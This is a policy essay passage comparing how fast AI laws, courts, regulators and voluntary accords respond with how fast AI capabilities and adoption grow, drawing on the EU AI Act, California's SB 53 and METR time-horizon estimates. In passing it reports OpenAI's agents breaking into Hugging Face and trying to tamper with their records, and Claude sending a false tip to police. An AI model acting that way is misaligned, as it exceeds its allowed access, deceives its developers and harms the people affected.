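The duties apply in stages. The dates in the table come from the law firm CMS and the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

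| Part of the Act | Original start | Actual or current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
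| Ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The postponements came from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025 that took effect the following July. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes them to late technical standards, which companies need in order to know how to comply, and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Tasos Stampelos of Mozilla had already warned, in NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*, that compliance would depend on standards and guidelines that did not yet exist.

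Rapid AI progress was not the official reason for the delay. A hiring tool built in 2026 still fits the category that the Commission wrote in 2021. But because of ordinary administrative failures, job applicants will have waited 80 months after the proposal for its protection. The delay is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the resilience they propose depends on the same kind of administration.

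### A ban within a year

The nudification ban shows how fast the EU can legislate when few people object. In January 2026 the chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, and the European Parliament announced it would seek a ban. Eunews reports that two parliamentary committees backed one on March 18, by 101 votes to 9. Legislators agreed on the final text in May, and the ban applied from December 2, less than 11 months after Parliament announced its plan.

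The timing of the Omnibus helped, because legislators could add the ban to a bill that was already on its way through Parliament and had to pass before August, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

Enforcement has been much slower. In June, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that only eight of the 27 member states had named an authority to police the market, and that most of those authorities could do little until national parliaments passed further laws. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators 15 months after the deadline.

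The ban is a useful test because it required no forecast of what AI would be able to do, yet member states were not ready to enforce it. Still, one day is too soon to judge a ban, and the possible fines are large, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### California's two attempts

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and made them liable for some harms. It would have covered models above set thresholds for training cost and computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics thought these thresholds would go out of date, so that the bill might cover routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous.

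A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on transparency. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the law's main duties. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their own models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

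SB 53 is a response to what Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people remain exposed to serious risks. The law is supposed to produce the evidence for later legislation. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

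The slow part of transparency policy is turning disclosures into information officials can check and act on. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, and California does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until January 2027. So a year after the law took effect, outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented anything.

The definition of an incident also looks too narrow, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so the company might have had to report the break-in only if the agents' attempt to tamper with their records counted as deceiving their developer. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On November 18, California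 published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

The critics of SB 1047 also turned out to have a point about thresholds, and the one in SB 53 is the best example so far of technical progress undermining a rule. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, were trained with fewer. Unless the state counts operations differently, some of the models the law was written for may fall outside its definition less than a year after it took effect.

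### Washington without a statute

The Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI laws, an approach called pre-emption. Congress could pass a statute to do this, but the Senate rejected a broad version 99 to 1 in 2025. The administration has since tried to do what it can without Congress.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for Congress under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments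 on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, and SB 53 remains in force.

The threat of a lawsuit may have had more effect than any of these documents. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notifying people.

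The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the leading federal bill is changing as a result. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Still, at a panel in December, neither a Utah legislator nor the head of a privacy group expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

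Agencies can move faster than Congress when they already have the authority. Most rule-making is slow because an agency has to consult the public and answer comments, but American export controls are largely exempt from that requirement. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to deal with a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It acted 18 days after a newspaper linked the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. But the department can loosen controls just as quickly, and by May it had used the same discretion to approve sales of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers.

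### Courts and existing regulators

General laws on negligence, fraud or copyright apply to AI without new legislation. Enforcing them takes time, because someone has to sue, gather evidence and usually prove harm, but this can still be quicker than passing a statute. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books, and in September 2025 a judge approved a settlement of $1.5 billion.

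On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the technology. They are using an ordinary legal tool to seek a result close to that of a superintelligence treaty. A court could order a temporary halt fairly soon if persuaded, but judges are normally reluctant to stop an industry because of harm that hasn't happened yet, and appeals could take years.

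Regulators of particular industries already have staff and legal powers, so the main question is whether those powers cover the new problem. When they do, regulators can respond very quickly. On June 10, 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the American securities regulator approved circuit breakers for individual shares. On the first day of the EU's nudification ban, the European Commission used its existing powers over online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In June, Luxembourg's data protection authority could act against the apps under privacy law but not yet under the AI Act.

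These cases support the normal-technology view, but in each one the harm had already occurred and an existing agency recognised it as its responsibility. No existing regulator clearly has the authority to supervise an AI system that a company uses only for its own research.

### Promises and accords

Voluntary agreements are the quickest tool because they don't require legislation. In early May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Trump administration was considering whether to require government clearance for some new models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the government's testing centre, CAISI, had meanwhile begun signing voluntary testing agreements with developers.

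Six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on September 29, within weeks of Amodei's call for a slowdown. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Musk, who signed it, described it as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading only its own.

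Making such promises binding is the slow step. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it sets no date for doing so. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

International agreement is slower still, because rival governments have to accept common limits and find ways to check on one another. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two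 weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A framework as vague as the Paris Call might be possible by then, but binding limits that both the United States and China accept would be far harder to negotiate.

### How far AI moves while a law is pending

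METR now estimates that AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 11.1 times in 40 months, growing about 2,200-fold. If a law came into force 40 months after a government proposed it, models that could do one-minute tasks at the time of the proposal would be able to do 37-hour tasks by then.

Progress was slower while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. METR's original estimate, based on models released from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, growth over 40 months is about 50-fold, or from one minute to just under an hour. The 50-fold figure therefore fits the AI Act better. The 2,200-fold figure is a forecast for the next law that takes as long, and it assumes the current pace will last.

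Business use of AI is growing far more slowly. In the Census Bureau's surveys, the share of American businesses using AI rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to about 25% a year later. If the share kept multiplying by 1.39 each year, it would triple to 75% in 40 months. If it kept rising by seven percentage points a year instead, it would reach only 48%. Answers to the survey's older, narrower question showed faster growth from a lower base, which would amount to an almost fivefold increase if it continued for 40 months.

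The table applies these rates to other measures. The last column assumes growth of 1.39 times a year.

| Measure | Months | Growth if doubling every 3.6 months | Growth if doubling every 7 months | Growth in share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 | 2,200 times | 50 times | 3 times |
| California, from the veto to SB 53 taking effect | 15 | 18 times | 4.4 times | 1.5 times |
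| Guterres's deadline for a global framework | 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times | 1.4 times |
| EU nudification ban, from announcement to application | 10.5 | 7.6 times | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 8 | 4.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor think law has to keep up with the adoption of AI. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. A law on AI in hiring protects people from the systems employers actually use. If the number of employers using them triples in 40 months, regulators will be busy, but they will have time to learn from complaints and court cases.

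People who hold the superintelligence view think the capability columns matter more, because a company could lose control of a system before any employer had bought it. The share of businesses using AI might stay at 25% throughout, so a government that waited for it to change would be tracking the wrong measure.

Each side is right about the harms it has in mind, so a government needs to follow both curves, with different laws for each. Laws also go out of date more slowly than the capability figures suggest. A ban on fake nude images doesn't need rewriting when models can do tasks twice as long, though a rule based on training compute or a particular test may need frequent changes. A 2,200-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean that AI becomes 2,200 times as dangerous.

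Cyber security is the hardest case for ordinary legislation. An open-weight model comparable to Mythos arrived less than five months after Anthropic gave the first defenders access. Every measure in the table took longer, even the Omnibus, which governments badly wanted to finish. Only voluntary agreements and powers that officials already hold can work that quickly, so legislators would have to grant any necessary powers in advance.

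### Making slow law faster

Several remedies would suit both views, because they let a government act early without being stuck with its first guess.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A bipartisan draft of a federal AI bill, published in June 2026, would have frozen state laws on AI development and required safety audits of the largest developers. Both provisions would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, objected to such a freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the rate METR currently measures, time horizons would grow a thousandfold in three years.

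Sunset clauses can also remove protections that people still need. An American law that encouraged companies to share information about cyber attacks lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. A scheduled review is safer, since the old rule stays in force until legislators replace it. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices. The nudification ban is some evidence that amending an existing law can be much faster than writing a new one.

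*Delegated thresholds* let an agency update technical numbers without a new statute. The European Commission can change the amount of computing power that triggers the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. It can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. If Kaplan's figures are right, California now has a good reason to copy the European approach. There is little evidence yet of how well the Commission will use its power, and its AI Office began enforcing the rules for these models only in August 2026.

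*Incident reporting* should let governments learn about problems sooner than they would from lawsuits or newspapers. But the federal draft and the state laws all rely on companies to notice their own failures, and a 15-day deadline that starts on discovery doesn't make discovery any faster. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, took two months to come to light.

*Outside evaluators* could find what a company has missed or would rather not report. The federal draft would have given licensed auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems every six months. At the current pace, time horizons would roughly triple between audits. That is one reason to prefer evaluators who stay inside the company, as Amodei proposes. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that this can work, because it informed the public while the acceleration was still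 under way. But Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish.

A law could give that decision to a regulator, though legislators would still have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. Utah is considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies hire their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said on the same panel that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure.
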